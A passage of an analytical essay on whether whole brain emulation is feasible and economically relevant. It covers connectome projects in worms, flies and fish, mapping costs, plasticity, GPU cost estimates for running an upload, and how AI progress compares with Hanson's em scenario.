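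OpenWorm, a community project started in 2011, filled many of the gaps with measurements from other species. Its simulated worm can crawl, but its neurons receive no information back from its body. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, adds that feedback. They modelled 136 neurons in detail and checked five of them against electrode recordings. They then adjusted the connections until the correlations between the neurons' activity roughly matched those in real worms. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does. But the model leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons and reproduces only this behaviour. Real worms also sleep, search for mates, and learn which smells go with food.

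Other researchers have tried to predict the worm's neural activity without modelling its biology. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate, based on how quickly errors fell as the data grew, that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

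Critics often cite the worm as evidence that emulation doesn't work. Schons answers that a small animal can be harder to record than a large one. That is fair, but it also means that decades of work have left the main claim untested. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. They have not announced a plan to fund it. Until someone makes those measurements, nobody will know whether adding them to the wiring diagram would be enough to emulate the worm. Davy Deng, a PhD student quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute, thinks studying a small worm is the most promising path to whole brain emulation.

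### A fish with its own wiring diagram

Schons expects the first good emulation to be of a larger animal, most likely a young zebrafish. It has about 100,000 neurons and a transparent brain, so a microscope can film most of them at once. Researchers from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one fish for two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. They then scanned the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. In early 2026, Schons wrote that the team expected to finish the connectome that year. Modellers could then check a model built from the fish's wiring against the activity recorded in the same brain, which nobody has been able to do for a whole vertebrate brain.

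### Did Eon Systems upload a fly?

In 2024, a project called FlyWire published a complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain. It covers the 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses in one female's brain. Correcting it took 33 person-years. Reconstructing a single fly neuron took about eleven hours of human work in 2018, but better software had cut that to about 20 minutes by the time of FlyWire.

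Shiu and colleagues used this map to build a model of the fly's brain. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. A connection's strength depends on how many synapses it has, and its sign depends on whether the sending neuron probably excites or inhibits others. The team had to fit only one number to data, which scales the strength of every synapse. They chose it so that strongly stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons made a feeding neuron called MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

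They then tested the model against experiments on real flies, mostly about feeding and grooming. It got 91% of 164 predictions right, such as which neurons would respond to a taste and which were needed for a behavior. That is impressive for such a simple model, and good evidence that wiring alone determines a lot about the feeding and grooming circuits. But the model's neurons are silent until stimulated, whereas a living brain is always active.

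In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had connected this model to a simulated body. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, wrote that the "uploaded fly" had 91% behavioural accuracy. That figure matches the result for the 2024 model, which had no body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company claimed this was the first time a complete fly brain emulation had produced several behaviours in a virtual body.

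Two days later the company published a more cautious account. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team combined existing brain and body models. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes information from the body's senses to the brain model, calculates the response, and uses the activity of a few neurons to steer the body. When virtual dust lands on the fly, for example, it activates touch neurons in the antennae. Their signals pass through the connectome to neurons known to trigger grooming, and the body starts to groom.

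Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs, and the brain model only sends them signals to turn or speed up. Eon Systems compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from its brain to its body. Eon used only a few of them and manually set how strongly each one affects the movement. Eon also calls the simulated fly's vision somewhat "decorative", because what it sees has little effect on its behavior.

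*The digital sphinx*, by University of Washington biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues, showed that a walking fly proves little. They put a model of the worm's connectome into a fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm neurons' activity into leg movements, and the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that any random network connected to the body in this way might do the same. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 work and is now Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed, saying that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly". Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 report, which discloses that he owns shares in Eon.

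The sphinx is an imperfect comparison for Eon's work. The Transmitter reports that Eon used the same kind of training as Brunton, but Eon describes setting connections by hand. One reviewer of *The digital sphinx* agreed with its criticism of Eon but faulted the team for not trying a shuffled or random network in place of the worm's. Another pointed out that crawling and walking both depend on rhythms, so the worm's circuits may have contributed something useful.

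If Eon's engineers ran the same test on their fly, shuffling the connections in the brain model, it would probably still walk, because the controllers produce most of the walking. But it would probably stop grooming when dusty, because the signal would no longer reach the right neurons. So the demonstration shows a real connectome linking a sensation to a suitable action. However, the 2024 model had already shown that for grooming and feeding, and adding a body provides little evidence about the rest of the brain.

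A newer connectome could replace some of the borrowed parts. In 2025 Berg and colleagues released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with about 166,000 neurons. Roughly 33,000 of them are in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which turns the brain's commands into leg and wing movements. Modellers could use the map to control walking with the fly's own circuits, though they would still have to work out how those neurons drive the muscles.

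### What would it cost to map a mouse?

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly. According to Schons, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that imaging a complete mouse brain to map it would cost $200 million to $300 million. Paying people to correct the software's mistakes in the map would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run for five years, and the whole project might take 17 years.

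Since then, proofreading has become much less of an obstacle. In May 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, a program that has learned what real neurons look like and rejects implausible connections. According to Schons, it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. If that held for the whole brain, Wellcome's estimate of the proofreading cost would fall to $90–260 million, and the total to about $290–560 million.

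New ways of preparing brain tissue could cut the cost further. In expansion microscopy, technicians soak the tissue in a swelling polymer that enlarges it up to twenty times, so that synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, also gives each neuron its own combination of proteins that works like a coloured barcode. The software can then recognise pieces of the same neuron even across a gap. In one test the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate, but the sample was only about one 45,000th of a mouse brain.

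Schons thinks these advances could cut the cost of a first map of a mouse brain to $100 million, though elsewhere in his essay he puts it in the low hundreds of millions. The higher figure seems safer, since nobody has used the new methods on anything close to a whole brain. The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have reconstructed in detail is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole. By early 2025 they had proofread the output fibres of about 1,700 of its 120,000 neurons. The next projects aim for 2–3% of the brain. Changes in American government funding seem to have affected one of them, but it is continuing.

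Even with a complete map, modellers would lack the activity data they need. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single neurons only in the top millimetre or so. Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record the whole mouse brain at once. If modellers can learn to infer activity from anatomy in fish and flies, where they can check their inferences, the method might also work for mice and people.

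### From mice to people

The largest piece of human brain that researchers have imaged well enough to see synapses is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole brain. It contains about 16,000 cells, and the first release included only 104 that people had fully checked. Scanning an entire human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working at current speeds.

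Computers can already *simulate* as many neurons as a human brain contains. Researchers at Fudan University in China did so in 2024 with about 14,000 graphics processors, running very simple model neurons for about five minutes of simulated time. They based the wiring on an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. Schons notes that the scan was a million times too coarse to show single cells, so the connections between individual neurons were guesses. The project was a useful test of computers but made little progress toward copying a person.

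Schons's estimates show how quickly the costs rise with the size of the brain. They assume that each stage succeeds before the next begins.

| Animal | Next wiring map | First convincing emulation | Possible date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or young zebrafish | Low hundreds of thousands of dollars | About $100 million | By about 2034 |
| Mouse | Low hundreds of millions | About $1 billion | 2030s |
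| Human | About $100 billion | Tens of billions | Late 2040s |

He calls the mouse and human figures optimistic and says that costs could easily be ten times higher. The human figures also aren't quite consistent, because the map alone would cost more than the whole emulation. He gets the $100 billion for the map by multiplying the mouse cost by a thousand, at today's equipment prices, so his budget for the emulation seems to depend on scanning becoming several times cheaper. To map a human brain for $1 billion, researchers would have to reconstruct each neuron for about one cent.

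Schons also expects the first human emulation to be generic. Its makers would combine data from many brains, so it would behave like a person but have no particular person's memories. That is a problem for the economic argument, which assumes that a trained worker can be scanned and copied. An employer who wanted a contract lawyer would first have to train the emulation in law, which would work only if the emulation could learn.

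### Brains that cannot learn

Most brain models can't learn, because their connections never change. In a living brain, synapses strengthen or weaken with use, some within seconds, and over longer periods new ones form and others disappear. Shiu's fly model has none of this plasticity, and Eon acknowledges that its own fly largely lacks it too.

An upload with fixed connections might seem normal for a short time, because activity already circulating in its brain could keep a thought going. The lawyer could perhaps take in a whole question and give a sensible answer. But she would form no lasting memories, so the next morning she would not remember meeting the client.

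A scan can't supply the missing rules of plasticity, because it captures the brain at a single moment. To learn them, researchers have to stimulate living neurons and measure how their synapses change, or compare the connectomes of trained and untrained animals. The comparison requires many connectomes, because individual differences could easily hide the effects of training. Even in genetically identical worms of the same age, as many as 40–50% of the synaptic connections can differ. Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial dataset on plasticity in zebrafish, the animal Schons considers the best first target.

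If the rules are much the same in everyone, researchers need to discover them only once, but they must scan the wiring of each person they want to copy. Discovering the rules could still be expensive if different kinds of synapse follow different ones.

A scan also misses the brain's electrical activity at the moment of death, but this is probably less serious. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brains show no electrical activity, and the patients usually wake up with their memories, so long-term memory seems to be stored in the brain's physical structure.

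### Does every molecule matter?

The physicist Richard Jones thinks the brain's structure is too fine-grained to copy. In *Your mind will not be uploaded*, he says scientists will probably map a human connectome within decades, but argues that the map won't be enough to simulate anyone.

Jones in effect denies that brains have the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap depends on. He argues that computer chips have it only because engineers designed their parts to behave the same way despite small physical differences. Nobody designed the brain, so he sees no reason to expect the same separation there. Thinking also physically changes the brain by altering its synapses.

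Jones concludes that the molecule is the brain's basic unit of information processing. Proteins open and close channels, release chemical signals and strengthen synapses by changing shape in response to their surroundings. A single protein can act like a logic gate, becoming active only when certain other chemicals are present. A true simulation would therefore have to model molecules, which Jones says is beyond any foreseeable computer. He is confident that nobody alive today will be uploaded, but less sure that uploading is impossible in principle.

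Hanson answered him in *Reply to Jones on Ems*. He argued that evolution does produce separate parts with distinct functions, which is why bodies have organs, and that engineers can model muscles and lungs without simulating each molecule. He also argued that a system that processes signals has to protect them from its other internal activity, so only a small fraction of its physical details should affect its output. His best example was the artificial ear, which 200,000 people had. Its makers didn't need to model the molecules of the natural ear.

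The example of the ear is weaker than it looks, because an artificial ear only has to deliver a signal, and the living brain can learn to interpret an imperfect one. The ear doesn't have to store memories. But Hanson is right that Jones's premise doesn't establish his conclusion. Molecules carry out everything a synapse does, but a few numbers might still be enough to describe how it behaves. Shiu's fly model supports Hanson here, since it includes no molecules and still predicts most of what happens in two circuits. Jones's argument is stronger for learning, because the fly model doesn't learn and the processes that change a synapse are molecular.

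Whether a scan can capture enough detail depends on how many measurements each synapse needs. If its size, its type and the amounts of ten or twenty proteins are enough, researchers might be able to collect them all. They have already used expansion microscopy to image more than 20 proteins in a single sample of mouse brain. Schons concedes that modelling a neuron accurately might take hundreds of such labels, which would be much harder. A 2015 blog post, *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation*, objects that the chemicals used to preserve a brain destroy the information about its proteins and ions. This is too pessimistic about proteins, since researchers can now label many of them in preserved tissue. The objection is stronger for ion concentrations, though a model might be able to recreate them from its own activity.

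### Two large projects that fell short

Sceptics can also point to two attempts to simulate brains. The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland spent years building a detailed model of part of a rat's brain. A recent version has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The project's founder, Henry Markram, said in 2009 that a human brain could be built within ten years. From 2013 to 2023 the European Union funded the much larger Human Brain Project, which he had helped to launch. It produced maps, software and computing services for neuroscientists, but no simulated human brain.

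Blue Brain started before large connectomes existed, so its modellers had to guess the wiring. They placed computer-generated neurons in a virtual block of tissue, connected them wherever their branches came close together, and removed connections until the density of synapses looked right. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the result was realistic only in a statistical sense. Two brains with the same density of synapses could hold completely different memories.

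A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* called Blue Brain a "failed" mega-project and a warning to anyone who thinks that adding more detail will eventually make a model work. The warning is fair, and it is also fair to distrust anyone who promises a simulated human brain in ten years. But these projects are weak evidence that emulation is impossible, because neither had the wiring of a real brain to work from.

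Even with the right wiring, a model can produce the right activity for the wrong reasons, because different combinations of settings can give the same result. The only way to tell is to disturb the real brain and check whether the model responds the same way. Testing the effect of every neuron on every other in a fly would mean testing almost 20 billion pairs. Pospisil and colleagues suggest using the connectome to choose which pairs to test, since only about 0.01% of them, or about two million, are directly connected. Nobody can do this in a living person, because the method requires genetically altering the neurons and shining light on them. A human emulation would have to rely on what researchers learn from animals and from small samples of living tissue that surgeons remove.

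## Would the first uploads be cheap and fast enough to matter?

Even if researchers solve these problems and the contract lawyer's emulation works, she will change very little if running her costs far more than hiring a human lawyer.

In his 1994 essay, Hanson described what uploads might be like with extremely good hardware. He assumed that running a brain model at normal speed takes 10^15 instructions a second and 10^15 bits of fast memory, and that uploads would run on nanomechanical computers, a design by the engineer Eric Drexler with molecular-scale moving parts. An upload could then have a body 7 millimetres tall, with the computer inside its head. Small bodies can move faster than large ones, so this one would move about 260 times as fast as a human body, and its brain would run at a matching speed on about 16 watts. Billions of these uploads could live in one high-rise building.

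Nobody has built a computer like that. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that an upload would need about 20,000 of the chips that AI companies use today. These would cost $40,000 an hour and run the upload at one to five times human speed.

### Counting the chips

The estimate starts from a fairly detailed brain model, one of two that Zanichelli and colleagues used as reference cases. The model divides each neuron into five compartments with separate voltages, and its synapses briefly weaken or strengthen with repeated use. The program updates every part 10,000 times a second.

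The memo assumes 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. Simulating one second of brain activity takes 3.45 million arithmetic operations for each neuron and 80,000 for each synapse. The total is

(86 × 10^9 × 3.45 × 10^6) + (170 × 10^12 × 80,000) ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second.

That is about 14,000 times Hanson's figure, and synapses account for 98% of it.

Nvidia's H100 AI chip can do about 67 trillion operations a second of the kind a brain model needs. At that speed, about 209,000 H100s could do the arithmetic. The chip also has much faster circuits for AI, but they are built to multiply large, regular tables of numbers, and the brain's connections are too irregular for them.

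But the chips would spend most of their time waiting for data, because the program has to read the state of every synapse from memory 10,000 times a second. Even if reusing data eliminated nine-tenths of those reads, the program would need about 900,000 H100s to do the rest quickly enough.

Nearly all of this work is unnecessary. Neurons in the brain's cortex fire only one to five times a second, so nothing happens at a typical synapse during more than 99.9% of the steps. An "event-driven" program updates each synapse only when a signal arrives. Between signals, the synapse's state fades along a known curve, so the program can calculate its current value all at once, in about 100 operations. If one signal arrives each second, the synapse needs 100 operations a second instead of 80,000.

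The whole simulation speeds up by much less than 800 times, because the neurons' voltages change continuously and the program must still update them at every step. Signals also have to reach synapses scattered across many chips, which GPUs handle badly. The memo's estimate of the overall speedup is 10 to 50 times.

Once the program does so much less work, the main limit is how much the chips can store. An idle synapse needs no arithmetic, but the computer still has to store it. If the upload can learn, each synapse needs about 32 bytes, for a total of more than 5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Storing some numbers less precisely reduces that to about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so one upload would need about 40,000 of them.

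| Version of the program | Main limit | H100s for one upload |
|---|---|---|
| Updates every synapse at every step, ignoring memory | Arithmetic | 209,000 |
| The same, including memory traffic | Reading data | About 900,000 |
| Updates only active synapses, and can learn | Storing data | About 40,000 |
| The same, with the weakest synapses deleted | Storing data | 10,000–20,000 |

Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so the 20,000 in the central estimate would cost $40,000 an hour. That estimate depends on deleting weak synapses, which nobody has tested in a detailed brain model. Without the deletions, the price is $80,000 an hour.

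The supply of chips is as big an obstacle as the price. The memo uses a forecast that the world's AI chips will be equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. Together they could run about 2,000 uploads, and 1% of them could run about 20. Shulman's project with a million copies would need 20 billion H100s, or 500 times the forecast supply.

### Why couldn't she run much faster?

Copying uploads can push down wages even if they think no faster than people. But a faster upload produces more per hour of computer time, and some of the most dramatic forecasts rely on uploaded engineers doing years of research in a few weeks.

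The program has to finish one step before it starts the next, because what a neuron does depends on the signals it has just received. Each step can take 100 microseconds at human speed, 20 at five times human speed and 10 at ten times. If the simulation is split across 20,000 chips, each chip holds about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds just to update their voltages. At five times human speed, that leaves about 9 microseconds for updating synapses and sending signals to other chips, but at ten times, the voltage updates alone take longer than the whole step allows.

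Adding chips would give each one fewer neurons to update, but it would raise the cost, and the chips would still have to communicate. At 100 times human speed, a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to reach another chip and return. At 260 times, a step lasts less than 0.4 microseconds, and even light travels only about 115 metres in that time. A very fast upload therefore needs a physically small computer, such as Hanson's nanomechanical brain, rather than a hall full of GPUs. Chips that hold distant parts of the brain might not need to exchange signals at every step, since signals in a biological brain take several milliseconds to travel that far, but they would still have to do the arithmetic for each step.

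Memory traffic may be an even tighter limit. By the memo's figures, an event-driven upload at human speed has to move about 11 petabytes a second. In theory 40,000 H100s can move 120 petabytes a second, but they reach only 10–30% of that when the data are scattered, or 12 to 36. That would allow one to three times human speed, so five times looks optimistic.

Real simulations are much slower than this. Fudan University's human-scale simulation ran at roughly 1/120 of real time, so its five minutes of brain activity would have taken about ten hours.

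### How reliable are these estimates?

The starting figures agree with the 2025 report, in which Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a human brain takes about 10^19 operations a second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. They expect event-driven programs to bring savings of up to a few factors of ten, which is more than the memo's estimate.

The later steps are less reliable. Most of the detailed calculations are in appendices that the memo describes as rough estimates made with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Nobody has published a test of event-driven brain models on tens of thousands of GPUs, so the overhead of sending signals between the GPUs is largely a guess.

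The largest uncertainty is how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" for this reason, and Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap gave a range from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second. Five compartments per neuron may be too few, and a realistic model might need hundreds. With 500, the arithmetic for neurons would grow about a hundredfold, and event-driven programming wouldn't help, because the voltages change all the time. One upload would then need about 230,000 H100s and cost $460,000 an hour. The model also leaves out the brain's non-neuronal cells and the chemicals that act on many neurons at once.

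Even an error of that size wouldn't make uploads cheap on today's chips. In the most favourable case, an upload would cost $20,000 an hour, which is hundreds of times what most workers cost.

### From $40,000 an hour to $50

An upload who costs $40,000 an hour has to become 800 times cheaper to compete with a worker who costs $50 an hour. That takes nearly ten halvings, since 2^10 is 1,024. If the cost halves every two and a half years, this will take about 24 years.

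The figure of two and a half years is an assumption. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, the peak arithmetic speed of hardware has tripled, while the speed of reading memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, arithmetic speed doubles in about 15 months, memory speed in about three years and link speed in about four. These figures describe performance, not price, and none measures the cost of storing data, which sets the number of chips here. But they suggest that a brain emulation would get cheaper more slowly than the headline figures for new chips imply.

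| Cost of one hour of the upload's work | Cut needed to reach $50 | Halving every 2 years | Halving every 2.5 years | Halving every 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 (no synapses deleted) | 1,600-fold | 21 years | 27 years | 43 years |
| $40,000 (central estimate) | 800-fold | 19 years | 24 years | 39 years |
| $8,000 (five times human speed) | 160-fold | 15 years | 18 years | 29 years |
| $400 (model simplified 100-fold) | 8-fold | 6 years | 7.5 years | 12 years |

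The third row shows how speed lowers the cost of an upload's work. The chips are needed anyway to store her brain, so if they can also run her five times as fast, she does five hours of work for what one hour would otherwise cost.

Simplifying the model could save far more time than that. If researchers found a hundredfold saving at the start, the remaining three halvings would take about seven and a half years.

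### Could better software make her cheap?

Some estimates of the brain's computing power are much lower than the memo's. In a report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) concluded that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain.

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways to estimate how much computing it would take to match the brain's performance. The method he trusted most estimates the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to do this, and it gave a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Another method starts with a part of the nervous system whose job machines can already do fairly well, such as the retina, and scales up the computing they use to the whole brain. He also used the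 brain's energy supply and the physics of computing to set an upper limit. He thought there was less than a 10% chance that matching the brain would take more than 10^21 operations a second.

About 15 H100s can do 10^15 operations a second for $30 an hour. If an upload could run on those, she would already cost less than the $50-an-hour worker.

However, Carlsmith estimated how much computing power is enough to do what a brain does "given the right software", which might be an AI program that works nothing like a brain. He also assumed that the computer had all the memory it needed.

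Other writers distinguish between doing the brain's tasks and copying its parts. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated in 2005 that it would take about 10^19 calculations a second to emulate the brain's synapses, but only 10^16 to reproduce what each brain region does. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the brain's computing power at 10^15 to 10^17, depending on what one counts, and warns that a computer with that much power wouldn't necessarily reproduce a human mind.

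The gap between 10^15 and 10^19 suggests that an emulation does a lot of unnecessary arithmetic. But reducing the arithmetic wouldn't make the lawyer much cheaper, because she needs most of her chips for memory. For $50 an hour, an employer can rent 25 H100s, which together have 2 terabytes of fast memory, or about a tenth of a bit for each of 170 trillion synapses. The memo estimates that it takes about 100 bits to record where a synapse is, what it connects and how strong it is. So on today's chips, a program that keeps a separate record of every synapse in fast memory can't compete on price with a $50-an-hour worker, however little arithmetic it does.

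In the central estimate, about 5,000 H100s could do the arithmetic, and the other 15,000 are needed for their memory. A machine with fewer processors and more memory, perhaps of a cheaper kind, could cost less, although it would probably run the upload more slowly.

Hanson thought engineers could make emulations several factors of ten cheaper without understanding the brain. Yudkowsky disagreed, and the chip estimates give each of them some support. Updating only active synapses and storing numbers less precisely reduce the requirement from about 900,000 chips to 40,000, even after learning is added, and neither requires a theory of how people think. But the price of $40,000 an hour already includes these savings, so Hanson's engineers would need to find others. Deleting synapses by trial and error might cut memory by another factor of two to ten. To cut it by a factor of a hundred, engineers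 would have to replace large groups of neurons and synapses with something much smaller that does the same job, and Yudkowsky's objection is most convincing there.

Distillation might make uploads cheaper to run, even if engineers don't know how the emulated brain works. They would record what the emulation does and train a smaller neural network until its outputs match. The smaller network could imitate one region of the brain or the whole person. AI developers already use this method to make cheaper versions of their models.

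The difficulty is getting enough examples. If engineers can train a separate network on the activity of each brain region, a short run of the emulation might produce plenty of data. If they can train only on what the lawyer says and does, each hour provides far less to learn from. The memo concludes that it may be fairly cheap to imitate someone's next few seconds of behaviour, but much harder to imitate how her beliefs and memories change over several years. To collect examples of those changes, engineers might have to run the full emulation for years. At $40,000 an hour, each year at human speed would cost about $350 million.

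Distillation could also leave the lawyer's employer with a simulation instead of an emulation. The small network might draft contracts exactly as she would for a week, then respond to a new law in a way she never would. Such a simulation would be good enough for many jobs. An employer could restart the network from a saved copy each morning and give it notes about the previous day.

So Yudkowsky was probably wrong that large reductions in computation require understanding how the brain works. But he may have been right about what would follow, because engineers who can train a small network to imitate a lawyer can probably also train it to outperform the lawyer.

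### When would the change be sudden?

If human uploading worked soon and uploads became cheaper only as hardware improved, the change would be gradual at first. Uploads would start as scientific experiments that cost $40,000 an hour. If that cost halved every two and a half years, uploads would be as cheap as a $200-an-hour professional after about 19 years, and as cheap as a $50-an-hour worker five years later. The public would have plenty of warning, though five years is a short time for uploads to become cheaper than everyone paid between $50 and $200 an hour.

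A breakthrough in software would cause a sudden change only if uploads were already close to competing with people. If a breakthrough in the first year made uploads a hundred times cheaper, the price would fall from $40,000 to $400, which is still more than most workers cost. If the same breakthrough came ten years later, when better hardware had already reduced the price to $2,500, the price would fall to $25, and uploads would be cheaper than many workers as soon as the new software was ready.

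The change could also be sudden if the first upload doesn't arrive until the late 2040s, as Schons guesses. An upload who would cost $40,000 an hour to run on today's chips would by then cost about $90 if costs halve every two and a half years, or about $20 if they halve every two years. There would be no long period of expensive uploads to serve as a warning, and even a tenfold saving from better software would make her cheaper than almost any worker in a rich country.

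## What changes if AI comes first?

Even at $20 an hour, nobody would hire the upload if software could do the same work for less. Hanson's forecast therefore assumes that AI is hard to build, which keeps people and their copies valuable as workers. If AI were easy to build, he thought, owning loyal human-level AIs might be like owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, and people would have hardly any reason to work except for pleasure. The assumption also mattered to Hanson because nobody can redesign uploads much if minds are hard to understand, so uploads would keep human motives and abilities.

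### Is AI still hard?

Hanson always allowed for computers that beat people at many specific tasks. His condition fails only when software can replace the whole worker. In *The Age of Em* he still expected uploads first. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had come in twenty years, and the typical answer was 5–10% of the way to human ability. At that pace, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries.

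Progress since then has been much faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The tests measure a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would reach 2,000 hours, a full working year, in a little under two years.

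AI does worse on work that nobody can check automatically. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Real jobs are also messier than test tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on AI's performance inside those companies. The extrapolated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. At METR's doubling rate, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 18 months, though Naam finds that the gap is growing.

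Some forecasters think the condition will fail very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that in 2027 AI will probably be able to replace even the best human AI researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

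Others expect AGI to take longer. The 2026 memo that priced the lawyer's chips predicts it within 20 years, and probably within five to ten.

If AGI took the full 20 years, it could arrive at about the same time as the first human emulation, which Schons guesses could come in the late 2040s. But he calls that date optimistic, and he expects the first emulation to have no particular person's memories. AI could also undercut contract lawyers before it can do nearly all the other mental work that people do. So AI will very likely come first, even if 2027 is far too early.

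### How soon after AGI could uploads follow?

AI that arrives before uploads might also help to build them. The same memo estimates that if a superintelligent AI took over the research tomorrow, a human emulation would realistically take over a year, or about six months if everything went right. AI could trace neurons through the images, plan the experiments and write the software very quickly, but it couldn't make cells grow or chemicals soak into tissue much faster.

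The first slow step is growing neurons. To learn how synapses change, researchers would turn stem cells into neurons and wait one to three months for them to mature. They would then stimulate each neuron, preserve it at a chosen moment and examine its molecules. Preserving a neuron kills it, so studying the changes after an hour, a day and a week would take three neurons. More money would buy more dishes of neurons, but if the first results raised an unexpected question, researchers would have to wait months for another batch.

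Next the team would test its rules on mice by scanning a mouse, running the model and comparing it with living animals. Forgetting to record an important protein would be a far more serious mistake with a person than with a mouse.

To prepare a human brain, technicians would then cut it into about 1.2 million one-millimetre cubes. They would soak every cube in gel, soften it, swell it in water, set it in gel again, swell it further and stain it. Including imaging, each cube takes four or five days, most of it waiting. Even with unlimited staff, the chemistry takes several weeks.

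Scanning could take the two to four months that the memo allows, instead of a year, if a project had between 48,000 and 96,000 microscopes instead of 16,000, along with more workers and laboratory space. But manufacturers now make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. Factories could start building the microscopes while the neuroscientists were still working, but only if somebody was willing to pay before knowing whether the scan would be useful.

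The delay could be shorter if simulation replaced the slowest experiments. A program that follows every molecule in part of a neuron would show a change from start to finish, not just at one moment. With today's methods, each simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one, but a very capable AI might find a cheaper method. The delay also depends on when AGI arrives. If it arrived in the late 2040s, human researchers might already have emulated a mouse and worked out most of the rules, leaving only the scan.

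The memo's six-month estimate starts at superintelligence, so any time between AGI and superintelligence would add to the delay. The estimate also assumes that every step works the first time. A careful team would probably want to emulate a monkey before a person, and to check that an emulation's memories and personality stay sound for months. Extra rounds of staining would lengthen the scan. The volunteer would have to agree to die, and a government would have to allow it. If AGI arrives in the next few years, a gap of several years before the first human upload seems more likely than one of six months.

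### Who would lend her the money?

By then the uploaded contract lawyer would be competing with AI. The 20,000 chips that run her could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, or about 200 if future models are much larger. A current model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while she would take several hours at $40,000 an hour.

Cheaper chips wouldn't help her compete, since they make the AI cheaper too, but better software might. If engineers simplified her 800-fold, she would need 25 chips, compared with the 8 to 16 that a copy of today's AI uses. She could then compete with a much larger AI model, but only if she worked equally well. Techniques that shrink an emulated brain would probably also help to shrink AI models.

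This breaks the chain of loans in Hanson's story. A lender pays for a copy because it expects her fees to cover the debt, but AI would already have pushed those fees below the cost of running her. People might still want to be uploaded to avoid death, or want a copy of a particular person, but that demand wouldn't make an economy double every few months. If AI comes first, uploading could still change human life enormously, but it probably wouldn't start the economic transition.

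### Which arguments carry over?

Most of the economic argument applies to AI as well as to uploads. A company that has trained one AI lawyer can run as many copies as it has computers for, and competition pushes fees down towards the cost of the hardware. The process has fewer steps than with uploads, because an AI doesn't have to agree to a loan or to being copied.

The hardware overhang applies to AI too, and is much larger. A million copies of an AI model that each need 8 to 16 chips would take 20–40% of the world's forecast stock of AI chips for the end of 2026, while a million uploads would need about 500 times that entire stock. Greenblatt and Mallen, two AI safety researchers, point out that existing factories could also make more AI chips. When they wrote, AI chips made up about 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker. Switching the rest to AI would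 raise AI chip output more than sixfold without new factories. So if AI can do the research, Shulman's project with a million researchers is far more plausible with AI than with emulated engineers.

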